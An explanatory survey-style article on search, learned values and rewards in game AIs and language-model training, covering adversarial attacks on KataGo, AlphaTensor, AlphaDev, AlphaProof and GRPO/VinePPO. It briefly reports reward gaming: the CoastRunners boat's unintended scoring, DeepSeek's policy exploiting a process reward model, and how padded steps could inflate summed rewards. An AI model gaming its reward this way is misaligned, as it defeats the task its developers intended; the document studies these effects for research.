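To see whether more search improved KataGo's judgement, the Go expert picked ten games that KataGo had lost and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 1,600 simulations KataGo chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But those games came from an earlier adversary, which had trained only against light search. Later training against much deeper search raised the average number of moves between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture from 6.4 to 8.4. The team also tested five positions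 from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move. Even with a billion simulations, it chose a losing move in all five.

### Defences up to 2024

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network running 32 simulations per move. Wang's team then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network running 4,096 simulations per move.

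Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might evaluate groups too locally to handle large rings.

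| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Positions from both attacks added, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
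| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, so an enemy group that had been dead comes back to life. This happens even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

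Every defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. The nine-round version lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier adversaries. A new adversary that had used less than 5% as much computation as the defence beat it 81% of the time, though it rarely won when KataGo searched more deeply. The transformer was vulnerable too, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

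### What each side can claim

The attacks fit Turner's prediction that the learned evaluator largely determines what the agent does. KataGo has the true rules of Go, yet it falls for a trap that a beginner could avoid, because its value output rates the position as won. The ring results are also a good example of a network learning something that only correlated with winning during training.

If Gwern is right, more search should bring play closer to the true result, and overall it did. He has questioned whether KataGo's losses are evidence against planning, since programs without search tend to be even easier to exploit. KataGo was also most vulnerable without search. His stronger claim is that search and training eventually remove the errors. This was true of the pass attack and of each particular ring attack once KataGo had trained on it, but not of ring attacks in general. Training can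 correct a value only if it includes similar positions, and self-play almost never produces these rings.

Losing to a trap doesn't show that an agent has a goal other than winning, since a person who badly wants to win can also misjudge a position. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In Go, winning the game and receiving the reward are the same event, so an ordinary game can't test for this preference. Turner might not count the CoastRunners boat as a reward optimiser, because it found an unintended way to score, which he treats as a different problem from seeking the reward signal for its own sake.

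### An experiment that could separate them

A better test would make the true reward conflict with the learned value and then vary the amount of search. For example, researchers could take a trained AlphaZero and change only the rule for scoring finished games, so that stalemate counts as a win for the player who delivers it. The unchanged network would still evaluate stalemate as a draw. They would then record how often the program plays for stalemate at different distances from the end of the game, varying the search from one simulation to many millions.

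Gwern's account predicts that the program will adopt the new goal wherever its search reaches a stalemate, and that a larger search will let it do so more moves in advance. Turner's account predicts that the old values will still decide most moves at any practical amount of search. Both could be right about different positions, so it would be useful to measure how quickly the share of positions that fit each account changes as the search grows. Resuming training under the new rule would then show whether the network's values also change in positions that self-play rarely visits.

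In MuZero, no number of simulations could reveal that the scoring has changed. Only further training could.

Researchers could test Turner's definition directly by adding a move that immediately ends the game and scores +1 without winning it. AlphaZero's search would favour this move soon after trying it, because the move would receive the highest possible score. The policy output alone would not have learned to favour it, because it was never trained on the move. The same trained network might therefore count as a reward optimiser only when used with search.

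## How have practical problems been turned into games?

Chess and Go come with a rule for scoring a finished game. To apply AlphaZero's or MuZero's method to a practical problem, an engineer has to write such a rule and decide what counts as a position, a move and the end of the game. DeepMind did this for video compression, matrix multiplication, sorting and mathematical proof. All four systems learned a policy and a value and trained with tree search, but each needed its own reward.

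### Video compression as a contest with past attempts

A video encoder, which compresses video, gives each frame a number called the quantization parameter (QP). A low QP preserves more detail but uses more bits. The user sets a target bitrate, which limits the bits per second, and the goal is the best quality within that limit. Choosing QPs requires planning because if the encoder uses too many bits on a quiet opening, too few will remain for an action scene at the end.

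In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to choose quantization parameters (QPs) for libvpx, an open-source encoder for the VP9 video format. The position consists of statistics from a first pass over the whole video, the quality and size of the frames encoded so far, the type of the next frame and the target bitrate. Each move sets the next frame's QP to one of 256 values, and the game ends after the last frame.

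The team measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average squared difference between the original and compressed pixels. It is expressed in decibels (dB), and higher is better. An obvious reward for the finished video is quality minus a weighted penalty for using too many bits:

$$\text{PSNR} - \lambda \times (\text{bitrate} - \text{target})$$

No single weight $\lambda$ suits every video. Suppose 50 extra kilobits per second (kbps) would add 0.1 dB to a static interview and 1 dB to a football match. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty for those bits is equivalent to 0.5 dB. The agent will then exceed the target on the match, because the extra bits add 1 to the reward and subtract only 0.5. On the interview it will go well below the target, because each 50 kbps it saves removes a penalty of 0.5 and lowers quality by only 0.1.

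When Mandhane's team trained MuZero on a weighted sum of this kind, it needed 256% more bits than libvpx's own method for the same PSNR. It exceeded the target by more than 5% about a quarter of the time and came within 5% of it less than 1% of the time. One would expect this if the weight were too low for some videos and too high for others, although the agent was also hard to tune.

The team therefore replaced the sum with self-competition. For every combination of a video and a target bitrate, the training program keeps a running average of the agent's past PSNR, $\bar{P}$, and of its overshoot (bitrate minus target), $\bar{O}$. A new attempt with PSNR $P$ and overshoot $O$ gets the return

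$$G = \begin{cases} \text{sign}(P - \bar{P}) & \text{if } O \le 0 \text{ and } \bar{O} \le 0 \\ -\,\text{sign}\big(\max(O,0) - \max(\bar{O},0)\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If past attempts exceeded the target by 10 kbps on average, an attempt that exceeds it by 4 kbps wins, whatever its quality. Once past attempts meet the target on average, an attempt that exceeds it by even 1 kbps loses, however good it looks. If the new attempt also meets the target, the higher PSNR wins, so 40.1 dB beats 40.0 dB.

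Nobody has to decide how to weigh decibels of video quality against kilobits of data, and a win counts as +1 whether the video is easy or difficult. The average of the agent's past results improves along with the agent, so the agent keeps facing an opponent of about its own strength, as AlphaZero does in self-play.

The result of this comparison is the value target for every frame. As in MuZero's board games, the loss has no reward term. One win or loss per video gives the network little information about how the encoder works, so it also learns to predict the quality and size of the last frame and of the whole video. Mandhane and colleagues found these auxiliary targets crucial.

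They tested the agent on 3,062 five-second clips at nine target bitrates:

| | libvpx | MuZero | MuZero with credit for saving bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved at equal PSNR | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Bits saved at equal VMAF | – | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Encodings over the target | 64.0% | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| Encodings within 5% of the target | 71.3% | 84.1% | 70.1% |

The version in the last column compares PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot instead of PSNR, which rewards the agent for saving bits when it can't improve the picture. The paper's headline figure of 6.28% therefore depends on a hand-set weight. The weight is less of a problem here because it matters only when both attempts are within the target, and small changes to it made no significant difference.

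The savings were small when quality was measured with VMAF, which is designed to match human perception. The reward was based on pixel errors, many of which a viewer may not notice. It also did not include the agent's decision time. In training, MuZero ran 200 simulations per frame, which is too slow for a practical encoder, so the team ran these tests with the policy output alone. The savings therefore reflect what the policy had learned from search in training and exclude any gain from searching while encoding.

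A drawback of self-competition is that the agent must encode each video several times at each target before the average is reliable. With 20,000 training videos and five targets, training required maintaining 100,000 averages.

### Matrix multiplication with a cost per step

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices (square grids of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The saving matters most for large matrices, because each entry can itself be a block of numbers, so each multiplication avoided is a multiplication of two whole blocks. Two 4×4 matrices can be multiplied with $7^2 = 49$ multiplications by using Strassen's method twice, first on the 2×2 blocks and then on the numbers inside them.

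Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero that searches for such methods. The position is a tensor $S$, here a three-dimensional array of numbers, which records the work still to be done. At the start, the entry at $(i,j,k)$ is 1 if the product of $a_i$ from the first matrix and $b_j$ from the second belongs in entry $c_k$ of the answer, and 0 if it doesn't. For each move, the player chooses three lists of small whole numbers, $u$, $v$ and $w$, and subtracts their products from the tensor:

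$$S(i,j,k) \leftarrow S(i,j,k) - u_i\, v_j\, w_k$$

Each move stands for one multiplication. The lists $u$ and $v$ determine which entries of the two matrices to add up before multiplying, and $w$ determines where the result goes. Strassen's method, for example, includes the product $(a_1 + a_4)(b_1 + b_4)$, which contributes to $c_1$ and $c_4$. In the game, this is the move $u = v = w = (1,0,0,1)$. When every entry of the tensor is zero, the moves form a method that is correct for all matrices of that size, so it needs no further testing.

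Every move has a reward of −1, so a method with 49 multiplications has a return of −49. If the game reaches its move limit first, AlphaTensor gets an additional penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of moves needed to clear what remains. If the limit were 60 and the bound were 12, the return would be −72. The agent therefore does better by getting closer to the zero tensor, even when it fails to reach it. The penalty is in effect what the agent would lose by clearing the remainder inefficiently, so unlike the targets in CoastRunners, it gives the agent no reason to avoid finishing.

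Most of AlphaTensor's games have more than a trillion possible moves, so its search considers only a sample drawn from the policy output.

AlphaTensor's network also predicts a distribution of returns, and the search uses an optimistic figure from it instead of the mean. A chess program has to play well on average, but someone looking for an algorithm needs to find a good one only once. Suppose one move always leads to a method with 50 multiplications, while another leads to 47 one time in ten and 60 otherwise. The second move is worse on average, at 58.7, but it is the better choice for finding a record.

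Fawzi's team supplemented self-play with 5 million problems whose solutions were already known. It is hard to break a tensor down into a few moves but easy to make one by choosing moves at random and adding them up, so the team created the problems that way. Training on both these problems and the real ones worked much better than training on either alone.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Fewest multiplications known before | AlphaTensor |
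|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | ordinary | 49 | 49 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 80 | 76 |

AlphaTensor's best-known result, an improvement on Strassen's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices, holds only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor improved on the best previous method for three of the 20 matrix sizes listed in the paper and matched it for the other 17.

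The reward did not account for additions, the time spent moving data, energy use or the build-up of rounding errors. The designers also restricted the lists to a few values, such as −2 to 2, which may exclude some good methods. Communications of the ACM described the results as more theoretical than practical at the time.

To find methods that were fast in practice, Fawzi and colleagues kept the game but added a second penalty at the end, proportional to the method's running time on a particular chip. AlphaTensor found methods for large matrices that ran faster than Strassen's on one Nvidia chip and one Google chip. These methods used the same number of multiplications as Strassen's and more additions, but the additions suited the way the software grouped operations. A method tuned for one chip did less well on the other. Minimizing multiplications and minimizing running time are therefore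 different objectives, and the designers had to choose between them or weight them.

### Sorting programs, built one instruction at a time

Sorting a long list usually involves sorting many very short ones, so software libraries contain special routines for three, four or five elements. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) used AlphaDev, another extension of AlphaZero, to look for better routines. AlphaDev writes in assembly language, whose instructions correspond closely to what the processor does.

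The position is the program so far and the contents of memory and the processor's registers after running it on a set of test inputs. A move adds one instruction from a limited set that excludes illegal and some redundant choices. The game ends after a limited number of moves. The reward combines correctness, measured by comparing the program's outputs with properly sorted sequences, and speed, measured by either penalising the program's length or timing it.

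A program's length is a good substitute for its running time when it has no branches, meaning that it runs the same instructions whatever the input. AlphaDev's program for sorting three elements has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version. For four elements both have 28, and for five AlphaDev's has 42 instead of 46. A brute-force search through about $10^{32}$ programs established that three elements can't be sorted with fewer than 17 instructions. AlphaDev saved an instruction on three elements by computing only the smaller of two numbers, A and B, where the human version computed the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so including C was redundant.

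A routine that accepts lists of different lengths does need branches, and length is then a poor guide to speed. Mankowitz's team trained AlphaDev separately on each objective:

| Routine sorts | Shorter than the human version, when trained on length | Faster than the human version, when trained on time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 elements | 36% | 3.9% |
| Up to 4 elements | 44% | 5.3% |
| Up to 5 elements | 45% | 5.8% |

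Timing a program reliably is slow, because other activity on the machine disturbs the measurement. The team took 1,000 measurements of a program across several machines and used the fifth percentile, assuming that disturbances nearly always make a program slower. AlphaDev couldn't take this many measurements during a search, so its network has two value outputs, one for correctness and one for time, and the search relies on the predicted time. The team had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs that AlphaDev generated.

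The developers of libc++, a widely used C++ library, accepted AlphaDev's routines after the team translated them into C++. The new routines were up to 70% faster for lists of five elements and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. Some of this gain came from avoiding branches rather than from the newly discovered shortcut. For five elements, the team used a 43-instruction program instead of AlphaDev's shortest because it led to faster C++ code, an effect of translation that the reward for length didn't measure.

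The tests can cover every possible ordering of such short lists. In another task, decoding numbers from a compact storage format, AlphaDev's program was about three times as fast as the human version for single values. But the correctness reward covered only 80 inputs, chosen to represent common uses, so a program could pass on all of them and still fail on others.

Tree search wasn't always necessary. Mankowitz and colleagues also tested a random search that makes small changes to a program and usually keeps the ones that help. Starting from nothing, it did worse than AlphaDev, even though it tried as many as 31 trillion programs and AlphaDev never needed more than 12 million. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on the routines without branches and used less computation, but AlphaDev still found faster programs for the routines with branches.

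### Proofs and the supply of problems

AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language with software that checks every logical step. In Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the position is the list of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a line of text that tells Lean to carry out a step, such as splitting a goal in two or running a built-in solver. The game ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

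Each tactic has a reward of −1, so a simple chain of 12 tactics has a return of −12. The value output estimates how long the rest of the proof will be.

Some tactics split a goal into several independent ones, all of which need proofs. The natural choice would be to add up their returns. AlphaProof uses the lowest one instead, so only the longest branch counts:

$$G = \min(G_1, G_2, \ldots, G_n)$$

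Suppose one way of splitting a goal leaves two parts that need 2 and 9 tactics, and another leaves two parts that need 6 each. Adding the returns gives −11 for the first split and −12 for the second, which favours the first. Taking the minimum gives −9 and −6, which favours the second, although its proof is longer overall. Hubert's team point out that taking the minimum encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

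AlphaZero can generate all its training positions from one starting board, but a theorem prover needs a supply of problems, and people have written very few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues collected about 1 million problems in ordinary language and used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them into about 80 million Lean statements.

Many translations may have been wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that is either provable or not. In training, AlphaProof was therefore randomly assigned to prove or disprove a statement, and it learned from success at either. Translation errors matter much more when someone wants the answer to a particular problem, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Human experts translated the competition problems.

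AlphaProof's network first trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean, so it didn't start from random play either.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again before answering. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practises on them. Hubert's team tested it on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), leaving out geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

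| Average computation per problem, on one Google chip | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

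A reward for short proofs doesn't measure whether a person could learn anything from them. A single tactic can hide a lot of work by a built-in solver, so a proof with few tactics isn't necessarily easy to follow. The reward also doesn't measure which theorems are worth proving, because the problems come from outside the game. Hubert and colleagues note that research mathematics also involves inventing new concepts, and leave mathematical taste as an open question.

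### AlphaEvolve and later results

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), has since improved on AlphaTensor without using AlphaZero's tree search. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic scorer runs each new version, and the better ones become the starting points for further changes. People still have to write the scorer, but they don't have to define a position or a list of moves.

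AlphaEvolve improved the code of a numerical optimisation program that searches for matrix multiplication methods, whereas AlphaTensor searched for them by playing a game. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the changes affected the optimiser, the starting weights and the loss function, and took 15 rounds of mutation. The improved program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. This applies far more widely than AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method, which works only modulo 2, because complex numbers include the real numbers. *AlphaEvolve* reports improvements on the best known methods for 14 matrix multiplication problems in all.

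The same approach works with quite different scorers. *Why Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve incremental math and server wins could signal future* (Buntz, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve gave Google's data centres 0.7% more usable capacity.

Gemini Deep Think and a system from OpenAI soon surpassed AlphaProof's silver medal at the IMO, both reaching gold-medal level in July 2025, according to the blog post *AlphaProof at the IMO*.

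### An exact checker and a closed set of moves

In all four games, a computer could check results exactly, and quickly enough to do so many times. AlphaTensor's program only has to check whether every entry of a tensor is zero. Lean verifies proofs mechanically, and a video encoder can calculate bitrate and PSNR directly. When checking was slow, as with AlphaDev's timings, a value output could replace most of the measurements. But an exact checker can still measure the wrong thing, as the small gains in VMAF show.

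Fixed rules also determined which moves were legal and what each one did. This is clearest for the 256 QPs. A tactic can be any text, so Hubert's team call the space of tactics open-ended, but Lean rejects text it can't execute and computes exactly what the rest does. A search can therefore explore tactics much as it explores chess moves.

An automatic checker seems harder to do without than a limited set of moves, since AlphaEvolve can make almost any change to a program but still depends on an automatic score. Having both does not guarantee success. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems at the 2024 IMO. With the same checker and the same kinds of move, it solved only 20.3% of past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

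## Do policy, value and search carry over to language models?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, so it is already a policy. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, describe the usual way of treating the rest of the process as a Markov decision process:

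| In a game | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Position | The prompt and the text written so far |
| Move | The next token, or a whole step of reasoning |
| Rules for the next position | Add the move to the end of the text |
| End of the game | The model stops writing |
| Reward | 0 until the end, then a score for the whole answer |
| Value | The expected final score, given the text so far |

Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so a program can look ahead without a learned model like MuZero's. The discount is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, as in chess. But there is no opponent, and the policy doesn't start out random, because the language model has already learned to imitate a large amount of human writing.

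The score can come from a checker or from a learned judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason using both. In mathematics, an answer earned 1 if its final result matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. For programming problems, the training system ran the code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine (AlphaProof avoids this problem by working in Lean). For requests such as creative writing, it used a reward model, a network trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to predict which one a judge would prefer.

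*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes reward models from value networks, which are easy to confuse because both read text and output a number. A reward model scores the finished answer and stays fixed during training. A value network, usually called a critic in this field, predicts the final score from any point in the text, and it has to keep learning because the policy keeps changing.

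### Tree search over sentences

A search over text needs a definition of a move. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, tried two options. If each token is a move, the tree becomes very deep. If each sentence is a move, the tree is shallow, but there are too many possible sentences to list. The program therefore samples candidate sentences from the language model at each position, and it can never find a step that isn't in the sample. In the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 out of four numbers, raising the number of candidates from 6 to 50 raised accuracy from 41.6% to 74.5%.

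The program, TS-LLM, is otherwise close to AlphaZero. One language model with 7 billion weights proposes the steps, and a second, built from the same original model, estimates the value of each partial answer.

Search uses more computation than writing a single answer, so Feng's team also spent a similar amount on sampling many complete answers and choosing among them with a learned judge:

| Task | One answer | AlphaZero-style search | Many answers and a judge |
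|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 41.4% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Game of 24 | 12.7% | 63.3% | 50.6% |
| Logical deduction | 48.8% | 99.4% | 83.2% |

On the word problems, the advantage of search disappeared. It remained in the two puzzles, where each position allows only a few sensible steps.

The value network had to be trained. In the Game of 24, a simpler search reached 64.8% with the learned values but only 21.0% when GPT-3.5, a much larger model, was prompted to judge the partial answers.

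Feng and colleagues then completed AlphaZero's loop once by training the policy on answers the search had found. Without search, the new policy solved 47.9% of the word problems, up from 41.4%. Sampling up to 100 answers per problem and training on the correct ones did almost as well, at 47.5%.

### Four rounds of search and training

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scaled the loop up to 747,000 mathematics problems and four rounds of training. Each move in its search is one step of reasoning with Python code for it, and the program discards any step whose code fails to run. A path scores +1 if it ends in the correct answer and −1 otherwise, and the search backs this score up to every step on the path. The next policy then trains on the solutions with the highest average scores.

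The averages also train a second network, the process preference model, which rates each new step. Guan's team found that even many simulations didn't give averages precise enough to rank one good step above another, so the network learns only to prefer the steps with the highest averages to those with the lowest.

The results for a model with 7 billion weights show how much each part contributes. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME is an American exam for strong high-school students that had 30 problems in 2024.

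| | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8% | 0% |
| Policy from round 1, no search | 69.6% | 3.3% |
| Policy from round 4, no search | 78.4% | 26.7% |
| Policy from round 1, search with the final preference model | 87.0% | 43.3% |
| Policy from round 4, search with the final preference model | 89.4% | 50.0% |

When the final preference model guided the search, even the first policy did much better than the last policy alone. The policy had therefore learned only part of what the search could find, unlike MuZero's policy in Atari, which hardly needed search by the end of training. With 64 solutions per problem instead of 8 or 16, the scores rose slightly, to 90.0% and 53.3%.

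The system was not trained only on its own output. A model with 236 billion weights wrote the solutions for the first round, and GPT-4 wrote some of the problems. Search also wasn't needed for a high score on MATH. A similar 7-billion-weight model scored 88.4% by generating the same number of complete solutions and using a much larger reward model to choose the best. On AIME, the same method scored only 26.7%.

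### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

DeepSeek released its paper on R1 in the same month, January 2025, and Nature published a revised version in September. DeepSeek had also tried AlphaZero's loop. It prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps, searched over them using a value model, trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why this didn't scale.

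The first is the number of possible continuations. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{5000}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens, far more than the number of possible chess games. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could add at each point, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning.

The value model was also hard to train. It guides every step of the search, so its errors directly affect the answers that the policy and value models learn from next. DeepSeek thinks AlphaGo's success depended on steady improvement in its value model, but couldn't get the same improvement in its own.

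The second problem, the difficulty of judging partial answers, seems more serious. AlphaTensor handled an enormous number of moves by sampling from its policy, as TS-LLM and rStar-Math do, but search also needs accurate values. As DeepSeek points out, a model reasoning at length may later revise or contradict what it has written, so an error halfway through doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer.

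DeepSeek says that its failures don't prove these methods can't work, and that search with an already trained value model can improve answers. It gives no scores for its attempt, so it isn't clear how far the attempt fell short.

DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It let its model write complete answers and rewarded the correct ones, without using a tree. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only in this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. During training, its answers grew much longer and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives within them, so one long answer can do some of what a search does.

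R1 had 671 billion weights, so a fairer comparison with rStar-Math is a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's answers. That model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 without tree search, slightly more than rStar-Math scored with 64 solutions per problem.

### A group of answers instead of a value network

AlphaZero's policy learns by copying the search. Without a search, a language model's policy has to learn from the result. It does this with a policy gradient, which adjusts the weights in the direction

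$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; A(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the weights that makes token $a_t$ more likely. The advantage $A = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$ measures how much better that token is than the policy's average choice. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

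Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard method, estimates the advantage with a value network. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value network. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

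where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

The mean of 0.25 estimates the model's chance of answering this question correctly, which is the value of the position before the first token. So GRPO still uses a value estimate for the start of the answer, but not for any later position. It also resembles the self-competition in MuZero's video compression, because it compares each answer with the model's own typical performance.

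DeepSeek sampled answers to each question in groups of 16. If only one of the 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of about 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. But if the answers are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. When the model gets a question right 1% of the time, about 85% of groups contain only wrong answers. Hard questions therefore create the same difficulty as the rare points in Montezuma's Revenge.

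DeepSeek dropped the value network for practical reasons. The network is another large model that takes up memory and computation, and PPO with a value network needs careful tuning. Its results depend heavily on a setting called $\lambda$, which controls how far the advantage relies on later value estimates instead of the actual result. On MATH problems, with a 16-billion-weight model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 and nearly matched it at 1.0.

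A likely reason is that with $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier, and bootstrapped values supply almost all the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the value at that token, so a poor value estimate adds noise but doesn't replace the reward.

### Which step deserves the credit?

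If one step of a long solution contains the key idea, GRPO rewards that step no more than the routine algebra around it. A good value network would give it more credit. Kazemnejad's team tested whether PPO's value networks do this in mathematics. The networks' value estimates for partial solutions were often wrong, and their rankings of alternative next steps were barely better than chance.

VinePPO replaces the value network with sampling. A program can return to any point in a text by feeding that part of it back into the model, so VinePPO has the model finish the solution $K$ times from there and averages the results:

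$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

where $\eta_k$ is one of the continuations and $R$ is its reward. Older Go programs valued positions in much the same way, with playouts. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. Take a correct solution in which only the second step contains an insight:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
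| Chance of success before | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance of success after | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Advantage of the step | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.10 |
| GRPO's advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In real solutions, too, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success.

On MATH and GSM8K, VinePPO did better than PPO and GRPO with models of 1.1 and 7 billion weights. Each round of training took longer because of the extra sampling, but VinePPO reached the other methods' best scores in as little as a third of the time. The team kept PPO's other settings the same, so the comparison with PPO is good evidence that more accurate values help. The models were small, though, and sampling at every step takes a lot of compute when solutions are long. R1, for example, used an average of 8,793 tokens per problem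 on a set of 2024 competition problems.

A process reward model offers another way to credit individual steps. It scores each step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. DeepSeek tried this and found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, that their correctness is hard to judge without expensive human labels, and that the policy learned to exploit the reward model's scores.

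Many process reward models estimate values rather than rewards. rStar-Math's averages, for example, measure how often a step leads to a correct answer. If training added up such scores as rewards, a model could increase its total by padding its solution with safe steps. In the example, each extra step that left the chance of success at 0.90 would add another 0.90. VinePPO uses the change in value, so a padding step adds 0. The changes add up to $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ however many steps the solution has, because the intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping.

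Guan's team compared outcome and process scores using the same policy. Choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model gave 82.6% on MATH and 26.7% on AIME, while search with the process preference model gave 89.4% and 50.0%. The difference includes the effect of the search, so it doesn't show how much the process scores add by themselves. These results are compatible with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek accepts that process reward models are useful for ranking answers and guiding a search, as rStar-Math does, but objects to using them as the reward in large-scale reinforcement learning.

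### The return of the value network

Some researchers concluded that the problem was how people trained value networks. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) describes two fixes used in Value-Calibrated PPO. Developers often started the value network from a reward model that had learned to score only finished answers, so the value network's first estimates for partial answers were biased. To address this, Value-Calibrated PPO trains the value network before the policy starts to change. It also uses separate $\lambda$ settings for the policy and the value network, so that the final reward reaches the value network undiminished.

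Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined such repairs with others, including a $\lambda$ that depends on answer length. They report that their 32-billion-weight model beat GRPO and DAPO, two methods without a value network, on AIME 2024. VAPO adds seven techniques to PPO, so the result doesn't show how much the value network contributed.

The argument for value networks grew stronger in 2026. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a value network learned more from the same number of samples across six mathematics benchmarks. Qi, Zhou and Lee's *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) matched or beat a group-based method while sampling only one answer per question. The method keeps value predictions within the range of possible rewards and, like AlphaZero, trains them on final results instead of bootstrapped estimates. The experiments used models with up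 to 30 billion weights.

Giving up groups also saves time, because a group can't be used until its slowest answer is finished. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates the value from the language model's own internal states, to avoid the overhead of a separate value network as well.

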